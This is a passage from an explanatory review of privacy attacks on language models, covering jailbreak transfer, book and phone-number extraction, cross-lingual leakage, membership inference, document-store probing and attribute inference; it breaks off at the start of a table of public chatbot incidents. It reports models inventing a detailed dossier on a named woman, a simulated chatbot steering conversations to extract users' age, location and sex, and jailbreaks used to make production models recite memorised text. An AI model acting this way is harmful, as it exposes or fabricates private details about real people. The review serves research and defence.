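| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of 5 judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best judge (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

A grader that labelled every reply a disclosure would have agreed with people 62 per cent of the time, more often than most of the guard models did. The agent's advantage depended mostly on the stronger underlying model. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent beat the best single judge by less than one percentage point and cost about 15 times as much per reply as the same model without tools.

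Some of the disagreement came from misreading. In one case, a prompt asked for a person's tax number in Base64, and the reply decoded to a harmless phrase. None of the eight graders identified the phrase. One wrongly reported that the reply decoded to a nine-digit number, and several others assumed that it contained the real tax number.

Other disagreements were about what counts as a disclosure. Three of six guard models classified a reply as a disclosure when the target model had written a placeholder instead of the number, and the other three did not. Their classifications also differed for a science-fiction story whose characters discuss how to find a man's bank details but never state them.

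Even a perfect grader in this study would not have measured memorisation. To the researchers' knowledge, the Enron emails do not contain the details that the prompts requested. Under its instructions, the grading agent must also label any specific value linked to a person as a disclosure: "Do not investigate origin or accuracy before labeling." So if a model makes up a passport number for a former Enron employee, the correct label is "disclosure". This rule suits a test of whether a chatbot complies with a harmful request, but the 218 disclosures are not verified leaks, and there is no reason to think many of them contain real details.

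Models can invent many such details. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected harmful text without a jailbreak by asking models to prepare test data for safety classifiers. The models wrote both the harmful requests and the replies. In one example by Kimi-2.6, a fictional user mentions payment records from three online services and asks who is behind them. The request includes no records, but the reply describes their contents and uses them to name a woman. It also gives her home address, date of birth, bank, job and approximate income.

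*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) documents a milder form of the same behaviour. In one example, a model described a fictional software engineer's apartment as modern and functional, although the user had said nothing about the apartment. The paper classifies such statements as grounded in evidence, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype or fabricated. A grader that looks only for specific personal details cannot make these distinctions.

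A dossier that the model invents can still hurt someone if the name or address happens to be real, because an attacker may use it to harass that person even though the model has memorised nothing about them.

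## Do attacks carry over to other models and languages?

Most of the controlled tests described so far used small open models and English prompts. Researchers use "transfer" for three different claims, and whether the results apply to other models and languages depends on which claim is meant.

An attack prompt transfers if it also works on another model. To show this, a researcher must send both models the unchanged prompt, ask for the same details, and check how often the second model gives them without the attack.

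Method transfer means the same kind of attack works once the attacker adapts it. The evidence should include what the attacker changed and how many attempts each model took. An attack that needs 5,000 attempts on one model and one attempt on another has transferred, but the two models require very different amounts of effort.

Shared memorisation means that several models have memorised the same personal detail because their training data overlap. Suppose two models each reproduce 10 per cent of a list of phone numbers. If they had memorised the numbers independently, about 1 per cent of the list would appear in both models' output. A much larger overlap suggests a common source, but only if the numbers are hard to guess, since both models may otherwise have guessed the same easy ones.

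### Between model families

The best-known evidence that attack prompts transfer between models comes from work on overcoming refusals. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the automated search that PIG later adapted. Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking tokens that made open models such as Vicuna comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They then tried the same strings on closed models. With several strings to try for each request, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 87 per cent of requests, GPT-4 to 47 per cent and Claude 2 to 2 per cent. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5.

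Later work found less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Models trained on human preferences between answers were hard to jailbreak even with strings optimised on those models.

Neither study measured leaks of memorised details. PIG's prompts carried over from open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the secrets they extracted were in the models' input. The repetition attack that made ChatGPT diverge and recite training data failed on GPT-4.

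*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on contact details. The researchers gave seven open models the same true prefixes for 3,000 phone numbers. GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile, each got between 138 and 495 numbers right. Four Llama and Qwen models, whose training data are not public, each got between 161 and 388. True prefixes therefore worked unchanged on models from three developers. The researchers did not report how often two or more models got the same number right, so the test does not measure shared memorisation.

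### Books from four companies' models

The strongest evidence that production models from several companies can reproduce training text comes from tests with books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 in August and September 2025, with only black-box access.

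The researchers gave each model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue the text word for word. If the reply roughly matched the words they had held back, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signalled the end of the book, or they reached a query limit. They supplied no other text from the book.

Gemini and Grok complied immediately. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers used a jailbreak that randomly changes the spelling, capitals and word order of the instruction until one version works. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

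| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the procedure for each model, so this is evidence only that the general method carries over. For example, they cut the maximum length of Claude's replies from 1,000 tokens to 250 because longer replies could trigger refusals. They make no claim about which model has memorised the most. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of the novel, but it gave more text from the books when the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4 per cent figure therefore partly reflects where the original procedure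 stopped.

The attacks recovered an unusually large amount of text from Harry Potter. Most runs recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, but Claude reproduced at least 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried the attack on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. No model could continue even its opening, which supports the view that the models had memorised the other passages.

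The researchers told the companies about the procedure in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results show how safeguards failed in 2025.

### Whether different models memorise the same text

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) also looked for shared memorisation of books, by comparing the text that their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced from plot summaries. The models tended to reproduce the most text from the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between models. They also tended to reproduce the same parts of each book.

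The researchers attribute this to shared training data. Of their 81 test books, 80 appear in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections that include pirated books. About 90 per cent of the reproduced passages longer than 150 words were missing from two large web corpora, so the models probably trained on whole books rather than excerpts from web pages.

However, the correlation depends on a disputed measure. The headline figure of up to 90 per cent of a book includes every word in a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper (2026), a co-author of the study of four companies' models, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper adds that a detailed summary in the prompt can reveal the book's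 wording, but accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

The paper's figures partly support the objection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, 77 per cent of the words they counted as recovered were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of at least 50. The result was much stronger for some books, such as the children's novel *Coraline*, 69 per cent of which GPT-4o reproduced in runs of at least 50 words.

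In Liu and colleagues' controls, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4 per cent on the same measure before fine-tuning, and comparisons with unrelated books also gave low scores. But these controls do not show how a fine-tuned model would score on an unseen book when given a detailed summary of it. All three models also received the same summaries, so passages that are easy to guess from a summary would make their results more alike. The long passages are therefore better evidence of shared memorisation than the correlation is.

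### Why books differ from phone numbers

Models memorise repeated text more readily, and a popular book has far more copies than a page with the number of Odile Marrash, the fictitious chess club secretary. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of training sequences. It treats these as averages for particular models and datasets, so they cannot give the risk for one person's number. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that earlier research had found Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily.

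When a model recites a book, each passage it reproduces becomes the prefix for the next, so a single opening sentence can lead to thousands of words. But an attacker who wants Marrash's number needs a prompt that leads directly to it. Reciting the rest of the club's page helps only if the model reaches the number without making a mistake.

A longer correct answer is also stronger evidence of memorisation. Nobody could guess 100 words of a novel exactly, but a model can sometimes guess a short ending it has never seen, as Cooper and colleagues found with Wikipedia articles. Digits are usually harder to predict than prose, so lucky guesses may be rarer for phone numbers, but a researcher would have to test this on numbers the model has never seen.

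The book results show that a production model can output memorised text despite its safeguards, but they do not measure how often models leak contact details.

### Prompts translated from English

Nazare and colleagues also tested whether a prompt in one language can recover a detail the model learnt in another. They took English passages from the Common Crawl part of the Pile, each leading up to a phone number, an email address or a Twitter handle. Gemma 3 27B translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, with instructions to keep the exact meaning, formatting and structure. The seven test models then continued the text from 200 tokens of context under greedy decoding, and only an exact match counted.

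The table shows how many details each model got right. Results for Italian and Spanish were generally close to those for French.

| Model | Phone, of 3,000: English | French | German | Email, of 4,695: English | French | Handle, of 9,005: English | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 138 | 3 | 1 | 267 | 42 | 505 | 228 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 256 | 4 | 1 | 442 | 70 | 694 | 236 |
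| GPT-J 6B | 495 | 18 | 5 | 726 | 121 | 1,020 | 426 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 161 | 32 | 6 | 167 | 78 | 340 | 255 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 388 | 111 | 55 | 329 | 195 | 548 | 492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 197 | 35 | 8 | 242 | 136 | 468 | 395 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 285 | 54 | 10 | 328 | 210 | 591 | 479 |

Translation reduced leakage far less in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models than in the three models trained mainly on English. Llama 3.2 3B gave 111 correct phone numbers in French, or 29 per cent of its English total, while GPT-J gave 18, or 4 per cent. Size does not explain the difference, because even the smallest Llama model kept a larger share of its English total than GPT-J did for every type of detail.

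Each of these percentages equals one language's leak count divided by the other's. Nazare and colleagues describe them as the share of English leaks that also occur in the other language, but the paper does not separately show how many of the same people's details leaked in both.

They also conclude that handles leak the most, but the test included three times as many handles as phone numbers. In English, five of the seven models leaked a larger share of the phone numbers tested than of any other type of detail. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, leaked 12.9 per cent of the phone numbers and 6.1 per cent of the handles. In French, it leaked 3.7 per cent of the phone numbers and 5.5 per cent of the handles.

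The German results for phone numbers seem to be low mostly because the models wrote fewer numbers, correct or not. Qwen2.5 3B wrote a phone number in response to 2,409 French prompts but only 235 German ones. When it did write one, it was correct slightly more often in German. Because of German word order, some translated passages may end where a number would not naturally come next, but the researchers did not test this and treat German as an unexplained exception.

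### Were the translations already online?

A model might complete a French passage because it was trained on the same French text. To check, the researchers searched the web for 200 translated samples for each type of detail and looked for archived copies of the pages they found. There were no exact matches. The closest text scored 47 on a similarity scale of 0 to 100, below their threshold of 90.

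This check is limited because most samples had no archived copy to compare, and many scored zero for that reason. Even so, a new machine translation of an obscure English page is unlikely to have been online already.

The more serious gap is that the search looked for passages, not the details in them. A company's phone number may appear on its English and French pages with quite different text around it. A multilingual model could then have learnt the number from the French text, in which case the French prompt would not have recovered anything memorised in English.

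### How much the exact wording matters

Nazare and colleagues also paraphrased the passages in all five languages. They told the paraphrasing models to change the wording and sentence structure but leave names, dates, web addresses and contact details unchanged. The table shows the effect on two of the test models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B: phone | Email | Handle | GPT-J: phone | Email | Handle |
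|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 388 | 329 | 548 | 495 | 726 | 1,020 |
| English paraphrase | 34 | 78 | 127 | 50 | 226 | 284 |
| French translation | 111 | 195 | 492 | 18 | 121 | 426 |
| French paraphrase | 35 | 44 | 96 | 22 | 71 | 168 |

Rewording a passage in English reduced Llama's leakage more than translating it faithfully into French. For GPT-J, this was true only of handles. The French paraphrases are the closest to what a realistic attacker could write without the original page, and they led Llama to leak about 1.2 per cent of the phone numbers.

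Paraphrases in the other languages are harder to compare because a different model wrote them in most languages and their quality varied. An automatic test of whether two texts have the same meaning gave the email paraphrases an average score of 91 out of 100 in German and 83 in English, but 47 in Italian and 41 in Spanish. Some of the very low Italian and Spanish results may therefore be due to poor paraphrases.

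### Evidence from the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one set of internal values into another. Nazare and colleagues recorded these values at the last token of each prompt in the four multilingual models. They then compared the values for the English original, *a*, with those for a translation or paraphrase, *b*, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

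The similarity is 1 when the two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For phone-number prompts in Qwen2.5 7B, the average similarity over all layers was 0.70 for French, Italian and Spanish translations, 0.62 for English paraphrases and 0.40 for paraphrases in the other languages. It was highest in the middle layers.

The researchers interpret this as a "cross-lingual bridge", a shared internal representation that lets a translated prompt retrieve a detail memorised in English. They suggest it might also explain why a fact unlearned in one language can still be recovered in another.

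The measurements are consistent with a bridge but do not establish one. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the middle layers to see whether the leaks stopped. They also did not compare prompts that leaked with prompts that failed, or with passages absent from the training data. Any model that works well in French might represent a faithful translation much like the original, even if it had not memorised the phone number that came next.

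Similarity also does not track leakage well across models. On phone-number prompts, the average similarity for French, Italian and Spanish translations was 0.70 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Llama 3.2 3B. Yet Llama gave about twice as many correct phone numbers as Qwen in French, and its French total was a larger share of its English total.

### Memory or clues in the prompt

Translation preserves names, digits, web addresses and page layout, so a French prompt can contain the same cues as the English one, such as a fax number that nearly matches the phone number. Nazare and colleagues note that pages often repeat handles near usernames and mentions, so prompts for handles are especially likely to contain such cues. Their study does not control for cues, so it does not show how much of each correct answer was already in the prompt.

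Cues probably do not explain most of the English phone results. Llama's correct answers fell from 388 to 34 when the prompts were paraphrased, even though the paraphrases were supposed to keep any other numbers on the page. GPT-J wrote 1,547 phone numbers in response to French prompts, but only 18 were right. If it had been copying digits from the English prompts, it should often have been able to copy them from the French ones too. Both results suggest that the models relied on the exact English text, as they would if they had memorised it. This is not certain, because paraphrasing can also change where a number would naturally follow.

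Llama's 111 correct answers in French are harder to interpret. Llama may have memorised some of the numbers from English text and others from French pages. It may also have continued a sequence visible in the prompt, such as a list of office extensions. A faithful translation preserves such a sequence, but a paraphrase can break it up.

The near-zero rates that Luo and colleagues found under cue control do not settle the question. Even before they controlled for cues, their largest model reproduced only 1 of 2,000 English phone numbers, while GPT-J's rate in the cross-language study was 16.5 per cent. The two studies used different models, web pages and prefix lengths. Even GPT-J's results varied, from 0.95 per cent of email addresses in Luo and colleagues' test on Enron emails to 15.5 per cent in the cross-language study, so the choice of passages and prompts clearly has a large effect.

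A stronger test would calculate the cue for every translated prompt and compare the results with those for pages published after the models' training ended.

There is better evidence that models can recognise memorised books across languages. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from books into languages in which those books had no published translation. GPT-4o still named the title and author 69 per cent of the time. This may not carry over to personal information, because a passage from a famous book may contain many clues to which book it is, such as characters and plot, while a web page has little that helps a model work out someone's phone number.

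### Whether some languages leak more

*The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2025) examines whether models leak more of their training data in some languages than in others. The researchers fine-tuned separate small models on English, Spanish, French and Italian medical text, then prompted each with fragments of its own training data and counted the distinct passages it reproduced.

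With five-word prompts, the Italian model reproduced over 8,000 passages, the Spanish model over 6,000, the French model about 1,200 and the English model fewer than 1,000. With longer prompts, the Italian total rose above 13,000. Membership inference, however, was most accurate on the English model, at 59 per cent, compared with between 51 and 54 per cent for Spanish and Italian and 50 per cent for French.

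Mishra and colleagues attribute these differences to features of the languages, such as how predictable neighbouring words are and how many forms a word can take. They describe Spanish as relatively resilient, although it had the second-highest extraction count. But each language had its own base model, with different pretraining, so the differences may come from the models. Four languages are also too few to separate the effects of the six features the researchers measured. They did not test contact details, or whether a prompt in one language can recover text learnt in another.

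Luo and colleagues tested the same multilingual models in 32 languages, so they did not have to compare separate models. Given true prefixes, the largest model reproduced 67 of 2,000 Swedish email addresses, 65 of 2,000 Finnish ones and 21 of 2,000 English ones, but none of 512 Chinese ones. Their explanation is that text in the Latin alphabet more often contains the letters of the address. In languages that use other scripts, prompting with a name worked only if the name was in Latin letters. A higher leakage count in one language can therefore mean that its speakers' email addresses are easier to guess.

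## What can prompts infer about a person or a training set without reciting it?

An extraction attack succeeds when a model outputs something from its training data, such as the phone number of Odile Marrash, the fictitious chess club secretary. An attacker can also learn about her from a model that never outputs the number.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
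| Choosing from a list | A sentence with her number blacked out, and a list of possible numbers | Which number belongs in the gap |
| Membership inference | A complete record, such as a letter about her | Whether the letter was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Text she wrote | Facts the text does not state, such as her age or city |

Choosing from a list and membership inference depend on what the model saw in training. Attribute inference works on text the model has never seen, so removing Marrash from the training data does not prevent it.

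### Choosing a detail from a list

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, defined three attacks by how much the attacker knows at the start:

- **Extraction.** The attacker has none of the training data and tries to collect as many real details from it as possible.
- **Reconstruction.** The attacker has a sentence from the training data with a detail blacked out, and tries to fill the gap.
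- **Inference.** The attacker has the same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one.

The attacker chooses from a list of candidates by putting each one into the gap, measuring the model's perplexity on the whole sentence, and picking the one that gives the lowest perplexity. For reconstruction, the attacker must first build the list by sampling possible endings from the model.

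A list of candidates helps an attacker because the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the others. Suppose a model gives Marrash's number a probability of 0.0001 and each of 99 other numbers a probability of 0.0000001. An attacker would need to sample about 30,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing her number, but could identify it immediately by comparing the probabilities of the 100 candidates.

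Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on datasets resembling private data and attacked them with and without defences. The defences included differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, and scrubbing, which uses software to blank out personal details before training. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

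| Measure | No defence | Differentially private training | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the dataset's details recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of details in the output that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct answers | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates: correct answers | 70% | 8% | 1% |

A random choice from 100 candidates would be right 1 per cent of the time, so the differentially private model still leaked some information. The scrubbing results look better than they should because the researchers used the same software to remove details and to count leaks. Any detail the software missed would have stayed in the training data without counting as a leak.

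Without defences, the attack was less accurate on the other datasets, at 50 per cent for Enron emails and 28 per cent for reviews of healthcare providers. With 500 candidates, the attack was still correct for 51 per cent of the court records. The researchers excluded any detail that GPT-2 predicted correctly before fine-tuning, so guessing does not easily explain these results.

Getting the right answer onto a list of candidates is harder for an attacker than choosing it from the list. In the Enron reconstruction test, the attack chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time when the right name was among its sampled candidates, but the right name was often missing. Phone numbers have far more possible values than names, although an attacker may have a short list from another source, such as a club directory.

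The attacker submits a finished sentence and reads the probabilities the model assigns to it, without ever asking for the number. Refusal training therefore does not directly block this attack, and the attacker does not need a jailbreak. The main obstacle is that an ordinary chat window does not show those probabilities. An attacker could instead show a chatbot the list and ask it to choose, but the chatbot could refuse. Lukas and colleagues tested only their own fine-tuned GPT-2 models, not deployed chatbots.

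### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If a clinic trains a model on letters about its cancer patients, learning that a letter about Marrash was among them reveals that she was a patient.

The basic test uses the model's loss on the record, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker flags a record as a member if its loss falls below a threshold. As in Carlini and colleagues' perplexity ranking, predictable text can look memorised, and several variants try to correct for this. One subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text. Another subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the record. A third uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text is likely to contain a few surprising words.

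Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Neither gives the probability that a flagged record is really a member. That also depends on π, the share of all tested records that are members:

P(member | flagged) = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

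Suppose an attacker tests whether each of 10,000 letters was in the training data, and 100 were. With a true-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 5 of the 104 flagged letters, about 5 per cent, are members. If half the letters had been members, as in most published tests, 83 per cent of the flagged letters would have been members.

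### Why membership tests struggle with pretraining data

Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five loss-based tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. No test reached an AUROC of 0.6 (0.5 is chance) on any type of text except computer code. These results are now out of date, but the reasons they gave for them are still relevant.

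One reason is that developers usually train large models for only about one pass over a huge dataset, so each record has little effect on the loss. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained for more passes over the same data, the attacks improved steadily. Another reason is that new documents repeat old text. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

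Duan and colleagues argued that some earlier tests succeeded because they compared old members with newer non-members, which a test can separate by date without detecting membership. When they changed a few tokens in real members, the tests classified the altered texts as non-members with high confidence. This is a serious weakness when testing for personal information. If a page in the training data gave Marrash's number in slightly different words from the attacker's copy, the test could classify the copy as a non-member even though the number was in the training data.

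These failures left open whether the tests were too weak or the signal was missing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a much stronger attack, called LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target, some with a given record and some without. The attacker then checks whether the target's loss on that record is more like the losses of the models trained with it or those trained without it.

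The researchers trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. With a typical amount of data and a single training pass, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It reached 0.797 for one model after ten passes. LiRA therefore clearly beat chance (an AUROC of 0.5), but only modestly under normal training conditions. Repeating the attack on a commercial model would require training many similar models, which few attackers could afford.

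Even when an attack correctly identified a record as training data, this did not mean that the attacker could extract its text. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The researchers then measured how easily the model would produce the next 50 tokens of a record when given the first 50. For the most extractable of the 713, an attacker would need over 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting those tokens.

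Lukas and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in their fine-tuned GPT-2 model. Sentences vulnerable to membership inference were usually vulnerable to reconstruction too. Their membership test had an AUROC of 0.96. Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves much stronger traces than one pass through a web corpus, so the clinic in the example has more reason to worry about membership inference than someone whose details appear on one page among billions.

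### Membership tests that see only text

Loss-based tests require token probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETAL, which estimates these probabilities from the model's text. For each token in a record, the attacker gives the model the preceding text and measures how close in meaning the model's next token is to the real one. A formula fitted on GPT-2 XL, whose probabilities are available, converts each similarity into an estimated probability, and the attacker uses these estimates to calculate the record's perplexity.

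On Pythia 6.9B, PETAL flagged 4.9 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, almost the same as in the worked example. The ordinary perplexity test, which uses the real probabilities, flagged 6.2 per cent. Hiding the probabilities therefore made the attack only slightly less effective, but both tests were weak. This benchmark also sorts Wikipedia texts by date, the flaw that Duan and colleagues identified. On web pages from the Pile, where contact details are more likely to appear, PETAL's AUROC was only 0.54.

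He et al. included case studies on two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, both now superseded. They mostly tested open base models, which continue the text they are given, whereas a chatbot may answer or comment on it. Chat training can also hide memorised text, as it did in Nasr et al.'s tests of ChatGPT, so it could make a member look like a non-member. Jailbreaks that restore text continuation might help, but getting past a refusal would not strengthen a weak membership signal.

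In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether a person, rather than a document, appeared in a model's training data. Their method asks the model who the person is and supplies up to 20 related names as clues. It then repeats the question with the clues reordered, some left out, or one replaced by an unrelated name. If the model learnt about the person in training, its answers should agree with one another. A classifier measures how similar the answers are to decide whether it did.

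On OpenLLaMA 7B, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the comparison was unusually easy. The members were people with Wikipedia pages, paired with clues from those pages. The researchers created non-members by joining parts of two people's names and adding clues from unrelated pages. The method may therefore have detected mismatched clues rather than a person's absence from the training data. A fairer test would use real private individuals, only some of whom appear in the training data.

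Refusals could also distort this method's results. A chatbot that declines every question about Marrash in the same words gives very consistent answers, which the classifier might treat as evidence that the chatbot has information about her. Zhu and Yang's main tests used open base models, so they do not show how often this would happen.

### Testing a document store

Many companies connect a model to a document store. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can test whether the store contains a particular document. Because the model gets the document from its prompt, this does not test memorisation.

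Makhlouf and colleagues reproduced an attack that splits a record in two and sends one part to the system. If the reply closely resembles the full record, the system's data store probably contains that record. The attack also uses the reply's perplexity, so it needs more than the reply's text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.577 to 0.895 across four public question-and-answer datasets. The choice of model seemed to matter less, but small differences in this study mean little because the same basic setup scored from 0.62 to 0.69 in different experiments.

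In other attacks, the attacker simply asks the system to repeat its documents or say whether a given text is among them. The *PIG* experiments showed that jailbreaks could make chatbots copy out secrets from their input, which is relevant here because a retrieved document is also part of the input. However, filters can recognise many such requests.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used ordinary questions to test whether a document is in the store a system retrieves from. The attacker already has the document and uses another model to write about 30 questions that are hard to answer without it. If the system gets enough of them right, the store probably contains the document. Testing one document cost less than two cents.

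A GPT-4o classifier built to catch such probing flagged 1.2 per cent of these questions, but 63 to 100 per cent of the queries from six earlier attacks. The questions ask for nothing a chatbot would normally refuse, so refusal training offers little protection and the attacker needs no jailbreak. The attack's main weakness is that models can answer many questions from general knowledge, which makes an absent document look present. This should be less of a problem with a private letter about Marrash, because a model is unlikely to know its contents otherwise.

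Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on systems they built from different models and search tools, not on a company's live service. The attacker also needs a copy of the document, so the attack reveals where a record is held rather than what it contains.

### Inferring facts from a person's writing

Attribute inference needs no stored record of the person. GPT-4 deduced that a writer lived in Melbourne from an online comment that named no city but complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre common there. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Beyond Memorization*, where they tested how well models can make such inferences from real writing.

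The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly sure of and asked nine models for their three best guesses at each. The models received only the comments, while the labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases.

GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Llama 2 7B got 51 per cent right on its first guess and Llama 2 70B got 66 per cent. GPT-4's accuracy varied by attribute:

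| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. The results therefore reflect inference from the text supplied, but the study's design makes them hard to apply to an average person. The answers counted as correct were the labellers' judgements, which the Reddit users had not confirmed, so the models may share some of the labellers' mistakes. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes. About a quarter of the original labels were in the easiest category, where the text often states the attribute directly.

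Removing the obvious clues gave only limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that blanked out places, names, dates, ages and other details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent, but it could still use clues such as regional slang.

Inferred attributes can help an attacker identify the writer of an anonymous post. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that sex, date of birth and postcode together identify between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population. An approximate age and a city inferred by a model are less precise, but they still leave the attacker with far fewer people to check.

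Staab and colleagues tested commercial models in use at the time, and the models rarely refused. Refusal rates ranged from zero for Meta's models to 10.7 per cent for Google's, and some of Google's refusals may have been reactions to subjects such as domestic violence. An attacker in 2023 therefore rarely needed a jailbreak. If a newer chatbot did refuse, a successful jailbreak would probably be more useful for inferring personal details than for extracting a memorised phone number, because the prompt already contains the evidence for the inference.

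The researchers also simulated a chatbot that steers the conversation to learn where users live, how old they are and what sex they are. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot was right 59.2 per cent of the time over 224 conversations. That average includes its guesses about sex, which were right 67.9 per cent of the time but would often be right by chance. The simulation does not show how real users would respond.

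### Results on newer models

Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues released. The models ranged from Llama 2 to the more recent Qwen3 and Gemma 4. The Qwen3 models were more accurate than the Llama 2 models, and Gemma 4 12B was more accurate than the larger Qwen3 14B. Newer models can therefore be better at this kind of inference without being bigger. Anyone can run models of this size on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor or block the requests.

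The comparison does not show why they are better. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, but the models also differ in design and later training. Gemma 4 12B judged the free-text answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured its own answers.

An inference can also rest on little more than a stereotype. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' illustrations, a writer's mention of buying tea and snacks counts as evidence that the writer is a man. A profile built from such guesses can mislead whoever uses it, and the person it describes may never find out.

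People are poor at noticing what their writing reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US adults short synthetic texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one personal attribute. The participants identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the text to hide it, but blocked the inference in only 28 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. Replacing specific details with general ones worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites were more effective than the participants' own.

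## What has happened with chatbots in public use?

Since 2025, journalists have reported several cases in which a chatbot gave out a private person's phone number or home address. None of these disclosures depended on a jailbreak. Some users were looking for a business and received a private person's number instead. Others were journalists who asked for someone's details.

| Reported | Chatbot | What the user wanted | What the chatbot gave | Likeliest source |
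|---|---|---|---|---|
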